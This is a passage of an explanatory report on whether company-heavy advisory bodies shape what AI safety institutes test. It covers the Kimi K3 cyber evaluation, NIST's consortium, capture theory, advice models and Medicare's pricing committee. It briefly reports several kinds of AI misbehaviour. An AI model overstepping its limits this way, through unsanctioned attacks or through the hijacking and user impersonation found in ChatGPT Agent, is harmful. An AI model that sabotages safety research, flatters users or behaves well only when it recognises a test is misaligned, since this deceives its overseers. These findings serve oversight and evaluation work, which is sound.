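# Does industry-heavy advisory membership change what AI safety institutes measure?

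## What do AI safety institutes measure, and who advises them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Kore and Dhawan list several kinds in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*: automated tests of capability, red-teaming (in which experts try to make a system do harm), studies of how much more a person can do with a system than without it, and tests of agents, which are systems that pursue a task with some independence.

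AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the government set up a taskforce on AI, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise it early access to their models. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 as their priorities moved towards security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and publishes as AISI. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since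 President Trump issued Executive Order 14434 in September 2026. NASA is revising its public pages to match, including Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024).

Both institutes concentrate on dangers to national security, though the UK institute covers a wider range of risks. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the US institute to work on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign systems, including by searching for hidden backdoors. Alongside its cyber and chemical-biological work, the UK's AISI has published studies of political persuasion, fraud, chatbots that flatter their users, and whether AI agents would sabotage safety research.

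The institutes get advice in several ways. NIST runs a consortium of outside organisations, many of them companies, that works with it on AI measurement. It also invites written comments on its draft guides, including one, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring "uplift", the help that an AI system gives to someone attempting a dangerous task. The UK institute, AISI, has recruited an advisory board and signed partnerships with developers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements and proposes working out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal technical standards. The companies whose systems the institutes test therefore also supply much of the advice on testing, and they know those systems better than outsiders do but have a stake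 in the results.

### Five decisions in one evaluation

An evaluation involves at least five decisions that an adviser could sway:

1. which harm to study;
2. which test to use;
3. where to put the risk threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer or government is supposed to act;
4. what access to the system to obtain;
5. what to publish.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes from July, contains all five. It evaluated Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by 27 July, which means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

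The published assessment of Kimi K3 covers only one harm, cyberattack. It leaves open whether the model could also help someone make a pathogen or commit fraud. The focus on cyberattack was easy to defend, since open weights would make the model available to any attacker who wanted it, but the evaluators could have chosen other harms.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that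 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

These figures depend on the design of the test more than they may appear to. The simulated network has no defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms. The UK institute tested an Anthropic model on the same network in the spring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It also reports that performance was still rising at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). An adviser who runs corporate networks might therefore object that the test overstates the danger, while one who worries about patient,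 well-funded attackers might object that it understates it. Both would have a point, and the published number would depend on whose advice the institute followed.

The institutes also combine results from different tests into a single score for cyber capability. Their method borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that infers the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of successes and failures. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91 per cent chance with 400 more points. The institutes gave Kimi K3's score a wider margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more areas of cyber skill.

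The institutes compared Kimi K3 with other models rather than against an absolute risk threshold. It performed "significantly below" the leading models and above GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. That comparison is fairly reassuring. But the institutes also concluded from the one completed attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it access. If they had set a threshold beforehand of completing the simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, Kimi K3 would have met it.

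The institutes' access differed between models. They could run only some of their cyber tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities, though the public versions keep those safeguards on. The difference in safeguards probably did little to distort the comparison, since Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But it does show how much a developer's cooperation helps testers. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked US developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies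 had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, when the administration dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

As the last step, the institutes published their findings on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the open weights were due, and they revised the page on 12 August. They included task counts, margins of error and the main weaknesses of the simulated network, though they could have published less. Kore and Dhawan note that the UK institute keeps some details of its methods confidential to stop anyone from gaming the tests. A developer could give the same reason for withholding a result it dislikes. The UK institute has still published unwelcome findings despite depending on developers. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried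 out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Capture and agenda setting

The worry about company advisers is usually called capture. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and that, as a rule, it is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. He reasoned that the state can pay subsidies, keep out competitors and fix prices, so firms have good reason to compete for its favour. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but later writers have attached it to him.

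An AI safety institute cannot grant those favours, but it can offer a company a reassuring test result, a method that suits the company's products, or a voluntary standard that competitors find harder to meet. These are worth less than a closed market, though they become more valuable if legislators or buyers later adopt the institute's methods.

Stigler's thesis is too sweeping to serve as a test of any particular institute. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a volume whose contributors found that critics often misdiagnose capture. Under their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, regulation must move, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry must have brought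 this about by its own "intent and action". A critic has to show both the shift and the industry's role in it, because the shift may have other causes and lobbying may fail. Capture also comes in degrees; in their conclusion to the volume, Moss and Carpenter call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

Capture, adapted to bodies that measure but do not regulate, means that an industry has caused a lasting shift in a public body's decisions, away from the public interest and towards its own. Reasonable people disagree about what the public interest requires, for example whether an institute with a limited budget should study cyberattacks before discrimination, so a critic who calls the institute captured has to defend a view of what it should have done.

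Agenda setting is influence over which questions people take up, rather than over the answers. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the classic account in their article "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Political scientists of the time often measured power by counting who won disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never start because somebody has limited public discussion to matters that are safe for them. They imagined a professor who privately resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to lose, so no vote takes place and the minutes don't mention the policy.

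A vote leaves a record of the question, the members' names and the tally. If some members have financial ties to a company and others do not, a researcher can compare how the two groups voted. Suppose instead that an adviser remarks at a workshop that tests of manipulation are too immature to be worth the money, and the staff never draft one. There is no tally to analyse, and the institute's list of publications looks the same as if nobody had thought of the idea. The staff may even drop a proposal without hearing any objection, because they expect a developer to dislike it and they need access to that developer's next model.

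Written advice can also leave little trace. When the US institute asked for comments on a draft guide to automated tests, it said in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it did not plan to publish them, although it warned senders that their emails might be subject to public disclosure. Some senders publish their own comments, as a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups did with its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which argues that evaluation standards "define what gets measured, how it gets measured". Readers can compare that letter with the final guide to see what NIST accepted, but they can't do this for a comment kept private unless they first obtain the email.

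### What counts as a change

An industry-heavy membership changes what an institute measures if the institute would set different priorities with a different mix of advisers but the same ministers, budget, staff and legal powers. Priorities here cover all five decisions, not only the choice of harm. The comparison needs a specified alternative, such as a membership with more academics, insurers or consumer groups. Any real institute has only one membership at a time, so an observer sees its priorities under that membership and has to infer what they would be under the other.

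A difference of this kind is not necessarily capture, or even bad, because industry advice can make a measurement more accurate. For example, an engineer from a developer might explain that a limit of 10 million tokens makes a model look weaker than it is, and the institute might raise the limit.

A large industry share does not show that advisers affect what an institute measures. If companies held seventy of the hundred seats in a consortium, and the institute it advised spent most of its effort on cyberattacks, the staff might still be ignoring the consortium. Academics and consumer groups in the same seats might also have put cyberattacks first. A third party could have caused both the industry majority and the focus on cyberattacks. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the US institute to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write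 voluntary standards (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Officials who followed that instruction would have worked closely with companies and favoured security tests whoever their advisers were. Companies might also join because the institute already studies what interests them.

The seventy companies also don't all want the same thing. A bank that buys AI systems may want harsher tests than the developer that sells them, and a developer of closed models may welcome tests that make open-weight models look dangerous. Affiliation, the degree to which an adviser shares the interests of those whom the advice affects, is what matters, and a count of company seats measures it only roughly. The count can also understate industry's influence, because a developer with no seat can stop an evaluation by refusing access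 to its model.

Better evidence would come from an institute whose advisory membership changed while its instructions stayed the same, or from advisers with and without a stake in the outcome who answered the same question separately. AI safety institutes are about three years old and have produced very little evidence of either kind. Drug regulators and other agencies have taken advice from interested parties for decades, and their advisers' votes are often on record.

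## Who sits in the consortia, and what can members do?

Companies and trade associations make up 58 per cent of the US consortium that works with NIST. The developers of the most advanced models, whose systems the US institute tests, make up about 5 per cent. Which figure matters more depends on what the other companies want and what members can do.

### Counting the members

NIST published the founding list in February 2024, when the group was still called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). The list has 225 lines, but one organisation appears twice, so there were 224 members. The table compares them with the members NIST listed on 20 October 2026.

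| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 10 (4%) | 11 (6%) |
| Other companies | 107 (48%) | 86 (45%) |
| Trade associations | 14 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| Universities | 38 (17%) | 44 (23%) |
| Non-profits | 52 (23%) | 33 (17%) |
| Public bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 224 | 190 |

Each organisation counts once, so Amazon counts the same as a small consultancy. The frontier developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, plus xAI in 2026. "Other companies" covers all other businesses, including banks and law firms. Trade associations are bodies whose members are mainly companies, and non-profits range from campaign groups to research organisations such as RAND. Centres of the same university count separately if NIST lists them separately; merging them would raise industry's share by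 at most one percentage point.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Microsoft owns GitHub, which is listed separately. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which appears in the table as a trade association. Apple, Databricks and Stability AI train their own models. If all five counted as frontier developers, the 2024 figure would rise from 10 to 15, which is 7 per cent of the list.

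The remaining companies have mixed interests. Bank of America, Pfizer and the tractor maker Deere, all on the 2024 list, buy AI, so they have reason to want harsh tests. Credo AI and Scale AI sell tools or services for checking AI systems, so almost any increase in testing brings them work. Consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte earn money by installing developers' models for clients, which gives them some reason to want the models to look good. The 58 per cent figure therefore overstates the developers' weight, but counting only the developers probably understates it.

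Industry's share was the same in 2026, but many members had changed. Bank of America, Pfizer, Hugging Face and Stability AI no longer appear, while Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Oracle now do. Non-profit membership shrank most. The missing non-profits include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US trade union federation), the research institute Data & Society and the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance are still members, and the Future of Life Institute and the World Privacy Forum have joined.

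The 2026 list is also much shorter than NIST's statements suggest. It has 190 members, but NIST reported more than 290 in December 2024 and still cited more than 280 when it renamed the consortium in May 2026. It has not explained the drop. The most likely reason is that existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay, and some may have refused it, missed it or still been negotiating in October. If campaign groups were more reluctant to sign than companies, the amendment would have changed the mix of members, but nobody has published evidence that would show whether this happened.

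### Joining the consortium

An organisation applies by sending a letter of interest. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice, asked each applicant to describe the role it would play, the expertise it would bring and the products, data or services it would use. NIST estimates on its current application page that the form takes about five minutes. In both documents, NIST promises to select among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and reserves no places for any type of member. In practice, this rule favours organisations that employ someone to watch for government notices, as large companies and trade associations usually do.

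NIST received over 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Even at the consortium's reported peak, more than half of those letters had not led to membership. NIST has not published a breakdown of the letters that would show whether industry holds most of the places because companies applied in greater numbers or because NIST preferred them.

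NIST has also changed its invitation in a way that could affect who applies. In 2023 it listed the expertise it wanted, including AI safety, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and "socio-technical methodologies", meaning the study of AI systems together with the people who use them. The current list drops all of these, keeps measurement, governance, system design, explainability and economic analysis, and adds security vulnerabilities. An organisation that specialises in fairness could still apply under governance or testing methods.

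Applicants who pass NIST's internal screening sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and intellectual property. By law the partner may give the laboratory money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner, so members cover their own costs. Early reports put the membership fee at $1,000 a year, but neither the founding notice nor the current application page mentions a fee. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May 2026 notice on a regulation-tracking site, describes joining as free. Even if there is a fee, staff time is the larger expense. A developer can spare an engineer for a task group more easily than a civil rights organisation with two technologists can spare one.

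NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* restrict membership to legal entities, so individuals cannot join on their own. They also require each member to name, in its agreement, every person who will take part, even someone who helps only informally or briefly. An independent researcher who has left a developer and knows its testing practices would need an employer or another organisation to sign on their behalf.

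The amended agreement also limits what members may say. It supplies one paragraph that describes the consortium and states that NIST does not endorse commercial products. Beyond that paragraph, NIST instructs that "further public statements should not be made," though members may repost NIST's own announcements. Members send drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, to NIST, where the press office reviews and clears them. Presumably this covers only articles about the consortium, although the FAQ is not explicit.

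Some of this is reasonable, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government seal of approval. But as written, the clause would also stop a member from announcing that its task group had dismissed an objection, or from explaining in public why it had resigned. The clause binds both OpenAI and a privacy group, but it probably hurts the privacy group more, because publicity is one of the few ways such a group can put pressure on an agency. A leading developer can complain privately to the staff who test its models.

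### Who chooses the topics

NIST chooses the consortium's tasks and takes instructions from the White House. The tasks in the founding notice came largely from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The notice that renamed the group, which NIST (2026) issued on 29 May, instead cites an executive order by President Trump and his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the application page, the focus areas follow "current domestic priorities", and activities may change when the government's priorities do. Six task groups now carry out the work, on subjects from documentation templates to chemical and biological security. Only members receive the complete list of activities and their goals.

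Members have more say over the work within a topic. One of the six groups has the job of identifying and ranking the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, with input from different kinds of organisation. This is a fairly direct way to set the agenda, because a gap ranked last is unlikely to attract money or staff. Another group writes "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that NIST then hands to private standards bodies. Many large technology companies also send people to those bodies, so a company can work on the same text at both stages.

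NIST still decides what to do with the results. It warns applicants that it can't guarantee it will use every submission, and its notices and FAQs mention no vote, veto or right to publish a dissent. A company majority in the consortium therefore can't outvote anyone. But companies still benefit from being the majority, because staff who consult the members will hear from them most often, and they may be the only members with relevant data on technical points.

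Much of this work also lies outside the US institute. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) places the zero drafts under its Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the institute. The laboratory also houses a programme for assessing the effects of AI systems, which another task group supports. The institute coordinates national-security testing through a task force whose members, as of March, were all federal bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. If NIST sets up research groups on national security within the consortium, it alone will decide who may take part, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the May notice. The consortium is therefore better placed to influence general methods and documentation than the choice of which model to test next for cyberattack.

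### A gap of about twenty months

The consortium has shown no public sign of activity for much of its existence. Its members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. They discussed priorities for 2025 and presented work on a risk-reporting template, methods for testing whether models help with chemical or biological weapons, and safeguards against misuse (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, 2024). NIST expected to admit new members in 2025 but did not reopen applications until May 2026. In July 2026, it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

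About twenty months separate the last meeting NIST publicised from the planned restart. Outsiders cannot tell exactly when work stopped, or whether it stopped completely. In its May 2026 notice, NIST described the research as "ongoing", although it also promised to resume it, and some task groups may have kept meeting without announcing it. In March 2026 NIST's slides still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its plans. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so even its earlier work was hard to follow. NIST does not appear to have published any results from the task groups since August.

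During those months, the US institute still evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a system for finding attacks on AI agents and released its draft guide to automated tests. Unless the consortium was meeting unannounced, its task groups can have had little to do with this work. Companies still had other ways to reach NIST. A request for information on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions, and three frontier developers had testing agreements with the institute by March 2026. The gap therefore weakens the case that consortium membership steered the institute in 2025 and early 2026, but it is little evidence for or against industry influence by other routes.

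### Does the law require balance?

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that industries were using government committees to lobby behind closed doors. An agency that sets up an advisory committee under the Act must file a charter, announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and let people inspect the committee's papers. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and for the committee's job.

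NIST has a committee of this kind, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which reviews the agency's programmes. NIST presented the March 2026 slides to this committee, and on one of them it asks which areas of AI interest the members beyond those it had presented. Outsiders can therefore see that the agency invited advice on its agenda, and can look up the members who gave it.

The consortium's founding notice, by contrast, cites the statute on cooperative research agreements as its legal authority. It does not mention the Advisory Committee Act, although it promises that the work will be "open and transparent". Whether the Act nonetheless applies depends on the consortium's purpose. The Act covers groups that an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice or recommendations. Federal regulations exempt groups that meet to exchange facts and groups whose members advise only as individuals.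 In a 1993 case over Hillary Clinton's task force on health care, the federal appeals court in Washington likewise distinguished a loose collection of people from an organised group with a fixed membership and a specific purpose.

NIST can reasonably argue that consortium members do joint research and give no collective advice. A company that contributes a dataset, or a university that helps design an experiment, is not really acting as a committee. The argument is weaker for the group that ranks gaps in evaluation science, because it has selected members and a defined task, and a ranked list of what to study next looks very much like a recommendation. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

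Even if a court did apply the Act, the balance requirement might change little. In 1983 the same appeals court upheld a panel of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. Anti-hunger groups had objected that nobody on the panel represented people on food programmes, but the court accepted that the panel's task was to apply private-sector management to government costs. NIST could similarly defend an industry-heavy consortium as a body for solving technical problems that companies understand. In 1989 the same court rejected a challenge to a federal committee on food safety, which consumer groups said lacked a consumer advocate. One judge in the majority thought the committee was balanced enough, and the other thought judges had no workable standard for deciding. The federal appeals court for the western states also found no workable standard in 2008,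 when public health groups sought representation on trade advisory committees.

Challengers do win extreme cases. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that a presidential commission on policing violated the balance requirement because its members all came from law enforcement. The AI consortium is far less one-sided, with more than seventy universities and non-profits on its latest list. The Act's openness rules would probably affect it more than the balance rule, because minutes and working papers would let a researcher compare what companies asked for with what NIST then published. But subcommittees that report to a parent committee can generally meet in private, and a good deal of drafting happens there.

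### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

Britain chose a small advisory board over a large consortium. In September 2023 the taskforce that became the UK institute named seven external advisers, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, other national-security officials and a doctor. None worked for a frontier developer at the time, though one, Matt Clifford, was a technology investor. A board like this has no industry majority and is easier to check for conflicts of interest than a large consortium. It also leaves the institute to learn about models directly from the developers, through partnerships that include no civil society groups.

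Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives companies a more formal role. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched it in 2023 to develop open-source tools for testing AI systems. It is separate from the country's AI safety institute. More than sixty organisations joined at the start as general members, but seven "premier" members were responsible for setting the foundation's strategic direction: the agency itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean company Aicadium. Six of those seven were companies, which a count of the whole membership would not show.

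The European Union's closest counterpart is JTC 21, a standards committee run jointly by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asked them for technical standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9 per cent for civil society. The 55 per cent is close to the US consortium's 58 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the European figure is a share of people and the US figure is a share of organisations.

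Despite those similar shares, members of the two bodies have very different powers. Experts on JTC 21 write standards, and national standards bodies then vote on them. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A developer that loses an argument in JTC 21 may therefore have to change its product or find another way to prove that it complies with the law, whereas one that loses an argument in the US consortium can ignore the resulting guideline.

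## What do companies know that an institute needs?

A developer can ignore a guideline from the US consortium, but an institute would struggle to do without the developer. Companies that build frontier models hold at least five things that the institutes lack or have much less of:

- the internals of closed models, meaning the trained parameters and the calculations inside a model as it runs;
- models that they have not yet released;
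- records of incidents, including real customers' attempts at misuse;
- computing power;
- staff who have tested several generations of the same model.

A company's model internals, incident records, computing power and experienced testers can all change a test result. Access to a model's internals may help a tester judge whether it behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Incident records show what attackers try, so a tester can check that a simulated attack resembles a real one. Scores can rise with more computing power, and were still rising when the UK institute's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview hit their token limit. Experienced testers know which tools and instructions get the best performance out of a model. Institutes depend less on companies for open-weight models, which they can inspect without the developer's help.

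OpenAI described such a case in September 2025. It said that early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf, helped the US institute's engineers understand how the system was built. The engineers later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could combine these with a trick for hijacking the agent to take over its computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The engineers might have found the flaws without early access. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting its cooperation as fruitful, although the finding reflected poorly on its own product.

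### Why biased advice can still inform

An institute can easily check some of what a developer knows. It can read test logs that the developer shares, and repeat the test if the developer gives it access to the model. Economists call this hard information. Soft information is a judgement that outsiders can't verify, such as an engineer's opinion that a model failed a task through bad luck and would normally pass. The engineer's employer has a stake in how the institute interprets such opinions, so it isn't obvious why the institute should listen to them.

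*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why a decision-maker should sometimes listen to an adviser whose interests differ from its own. In the model, the adviser knows the facts and the decision-maker doesn't. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the message proves nothing. Both know that the adviser wants a somewhat different decision from the one the decision-maker would make with full knowledge. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing behaviour alone, the adviser divides the range of possible facts into bands and in effect reports only which band contains the truth.

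Suppose a model's true safety margin is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the institute wants to estimate it as accurately as possible. The developer knows the margin and wants the institute's estimate to exceed it by *b*, here 0.05. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the institute's estimate and the estimate that side prefers.

The developer can't credibly report the exact margin. If the institute believed exact reports, a developer with a margin of 0.30 would report 0.35. The institute would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would add more, and eventually the institute would learn nothing from the reports. A broad band can remain credible because the developer can exaggerate only by reporting the next band, which may lead the institute to a higher estimate than the developer wants.

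When the institute hears a band, its best estimate is the midpoint. At the cut between two bands, the developer must therefore be equally content with either midpoint, or it would misreport margins close to the cut. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on models of this type, reduces the condition to one equation:

next cut = 2 × this cut − previous cut + 4*b*

Each band is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. Three bands have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13. A fourth band won't fit, because the extra widths alone would come to 1.2.

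| True margin | Developer's report | Institute's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | low | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | middle | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | high | 0.73 |

Suppose a developer's model has a margin of 0.10, but the developer would like an estimate of 0.15. If the developer honestly reports "low", the estimate is 0.07, which is 0.08 below what it wants. If it falsely reports "middle", the estimate is 0.30, which is 0.15 above what it wants, so the developer does better to tell the truth.

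Without advice, the institute would guess 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. With advice, the expected squared error within a band of width *w* is *w*²/12. Weighting each band by the chance that the margin falls in it gives a total of about 0.016, so the biased developer's advice removes about four-fifths of the error. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the range can't be divided into even two bands, and the developer can't say anything credible about the margin.

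The bands are narrowest at the bottom, so a developer that has a reason to reassure the institute tells it much more by admitting a problem than by saying a model is safe.

This assumes that the developer wants an estimate only slightly above the truth. A company that wanted the highest mark whatever the facts would always report the top band, and the institute would learn to ignore it. But the institute might still believe that company when it compares two options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which good it sells, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. By the same reasoning, an institute could trust a developer's opinion on which of two tests is more accurate if the developer expected the same mark from both.

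An institute can also consult several companies. In theory, a decision-maker with two fully informed advisers can get the whole truth by responding to any disagreement between them with a decision both dislike. Wolitzky warns that the simplest version of this result depends on an assumption that may not be realistic. Rival developers also don't know each other's unreleased models well enough to be fully informed advisers, although they may know enough to challenge each other's claims about testing methods.

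### When handing over the decision beats asking for advice

In the example above, the institute loses accuracy because the developer can't be both precise and credible. The institute could avoid that loss by letting the developer choose the estimate. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a decision-maker does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to rely on the agent's reports, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

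With *b* at 0.05, a developer that controlled the estimate would always publish one exactly 0.05 too high. The squared error would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error under advice. In this uniform case, letting the developer decide produces a smaller error than taking its advice at every value of *b* for which advice works at all, and a smaller error than guessing as long as *b* is below about 0.29.

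It would be rash to let developers grade their own models on this basis. Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but overestimating a safety margin is worse. The developer's errors would also all favour the developer, whereas the institute's estimates under advice are right on average. If a government required a margin of at least 0.50, every model with a true margin between 0.45 and 0.50 would wrongly pass. The institute would also have to know that *b* was small, and critics of company advisers doubt that it is.

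Dessein also identified cases in which the decision-maker does best by handing control to an intermediary, and found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* disputes his preference for delegation. In its model, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one whose bias runs the opposite way. The senior official's filtering makes the junior's information more credible, so the minister can do better by keeping the decision. The US consortium is not an intermediary in Dessein's sense, because NIST decides what to do with its work. Medicare relies on a committee that comes much closer to being one.

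### How doctors help to set Medicare's prices

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors about $70 billion a year at prices it sets by formula. The formula adds up points for the doctor's work, the running costs of the practice and liability insurance, adjusts them for local costs, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount, about $36 a point in 2014. The doctor's work makes up roughly half the payment. Officials have no easy way to judge how much effort one operation takes compared with another, so they ask a committee of doctors convened by the American Medical Association, the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC).

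Specialty societies hold 25 seats, 21 of them permanent, on the committee that advises Medicare on service prices. The committee reviews 200 to 300 services a year and meets behind closed doors, according to the Stanford Department of Medicine's *Committee That Advises Medicare on Service Prices Is Biased*. For each service, one or more specialty societies survey their members about how long the work takes and how hard it is, then propose how many points the service should get. The committee questions the societies and needs a two-thirds vote to pass the proposal. Medicare has historically accepted about 90 per cent of the committee's recommendations, so in practice it has left most of the decision to the committee.

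In *Industry Input in Policy Making* (2019), Chan and Dickstein tested whether the committee favours specialties whose interests resemble its members' own. Their 2018 working paper, *Industry Input in Policymaking*, gives the method and detailed figures, and covers 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013.

Chan and Dickstein measured affiliation between specialties by calculating the share of each specialty's work that came from each of 11,252 billable procedures. Two specialties with identical shares would gain or lose the same proportion of revenue from any change in prices, so their financial interests coincide. Affiliation falls as the straight-line distance between their shares grows. A hand surgeon who never operates on spines may still support a higher price for spinal surgery, because hand surgeons share many other procedures with the orthopaedic surgeons who propose it. To score a proposal,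 Chan and Dickstein matched each committee member with the closest of the proposing specialties and averaged the results across the committee.

Closely affiliated specialties might receive higher prices because they perform more demanding work, so Chan and Dickstein compared proposals at the same meeting and adjusted for which specialties usually perform each procedure. Most of the remaining variation in affiliation came from which eligible societies joined each proposal. That seems to depend partly on chance, such as whether a society was busy with another proposal. After these adjustments, affiliation was unrelated to the prices predicted from patients' characteristics, which supports the view that affiliation itself affects prices.

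An increase of one standard deviation in affiliation raised the price by about 10 per cent, and moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised it by 17 per cent. If every proposal had the same affiliation and Medicare's budget stayed fixed, about 1.9 per cent of revenue would move between specialties, or $1.3 billion a year in Medicare spending. Emergency medicine, which has few allies because it uses its own billing codes, would gain 17 per cent.

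Chan and Dickstein think higher prices are unlikely to come from the committee knowing more about work close to its own. Better knowledge should make prices more accurate, which would mean raising some and lowering others. An unbiased committee that knew it tended to underprice unfamiliar work could correct for that. They also found little sign that the effect depended on whether members performed the procedure themselves.

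Their results give more cause for concern about members' affiliations than about the number of seats. They simulated a committee with seats in proportion to the number of doctors in each specialty, a reform that critics have long wanted. Internal medicine's average number of seats would have risen from 1.5 to 4, but its revenue would have risen by less than 1 per cent, because it already benefits from its overlap with other specialties, many of which also earn much of their income from ordinary office visits. Something similar could happen in an AI consortium. Replacing a developer with a consultancy that installs the developer's models would lower the count of developers without greatly changing the interests represented.

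### What Medicare gets in return

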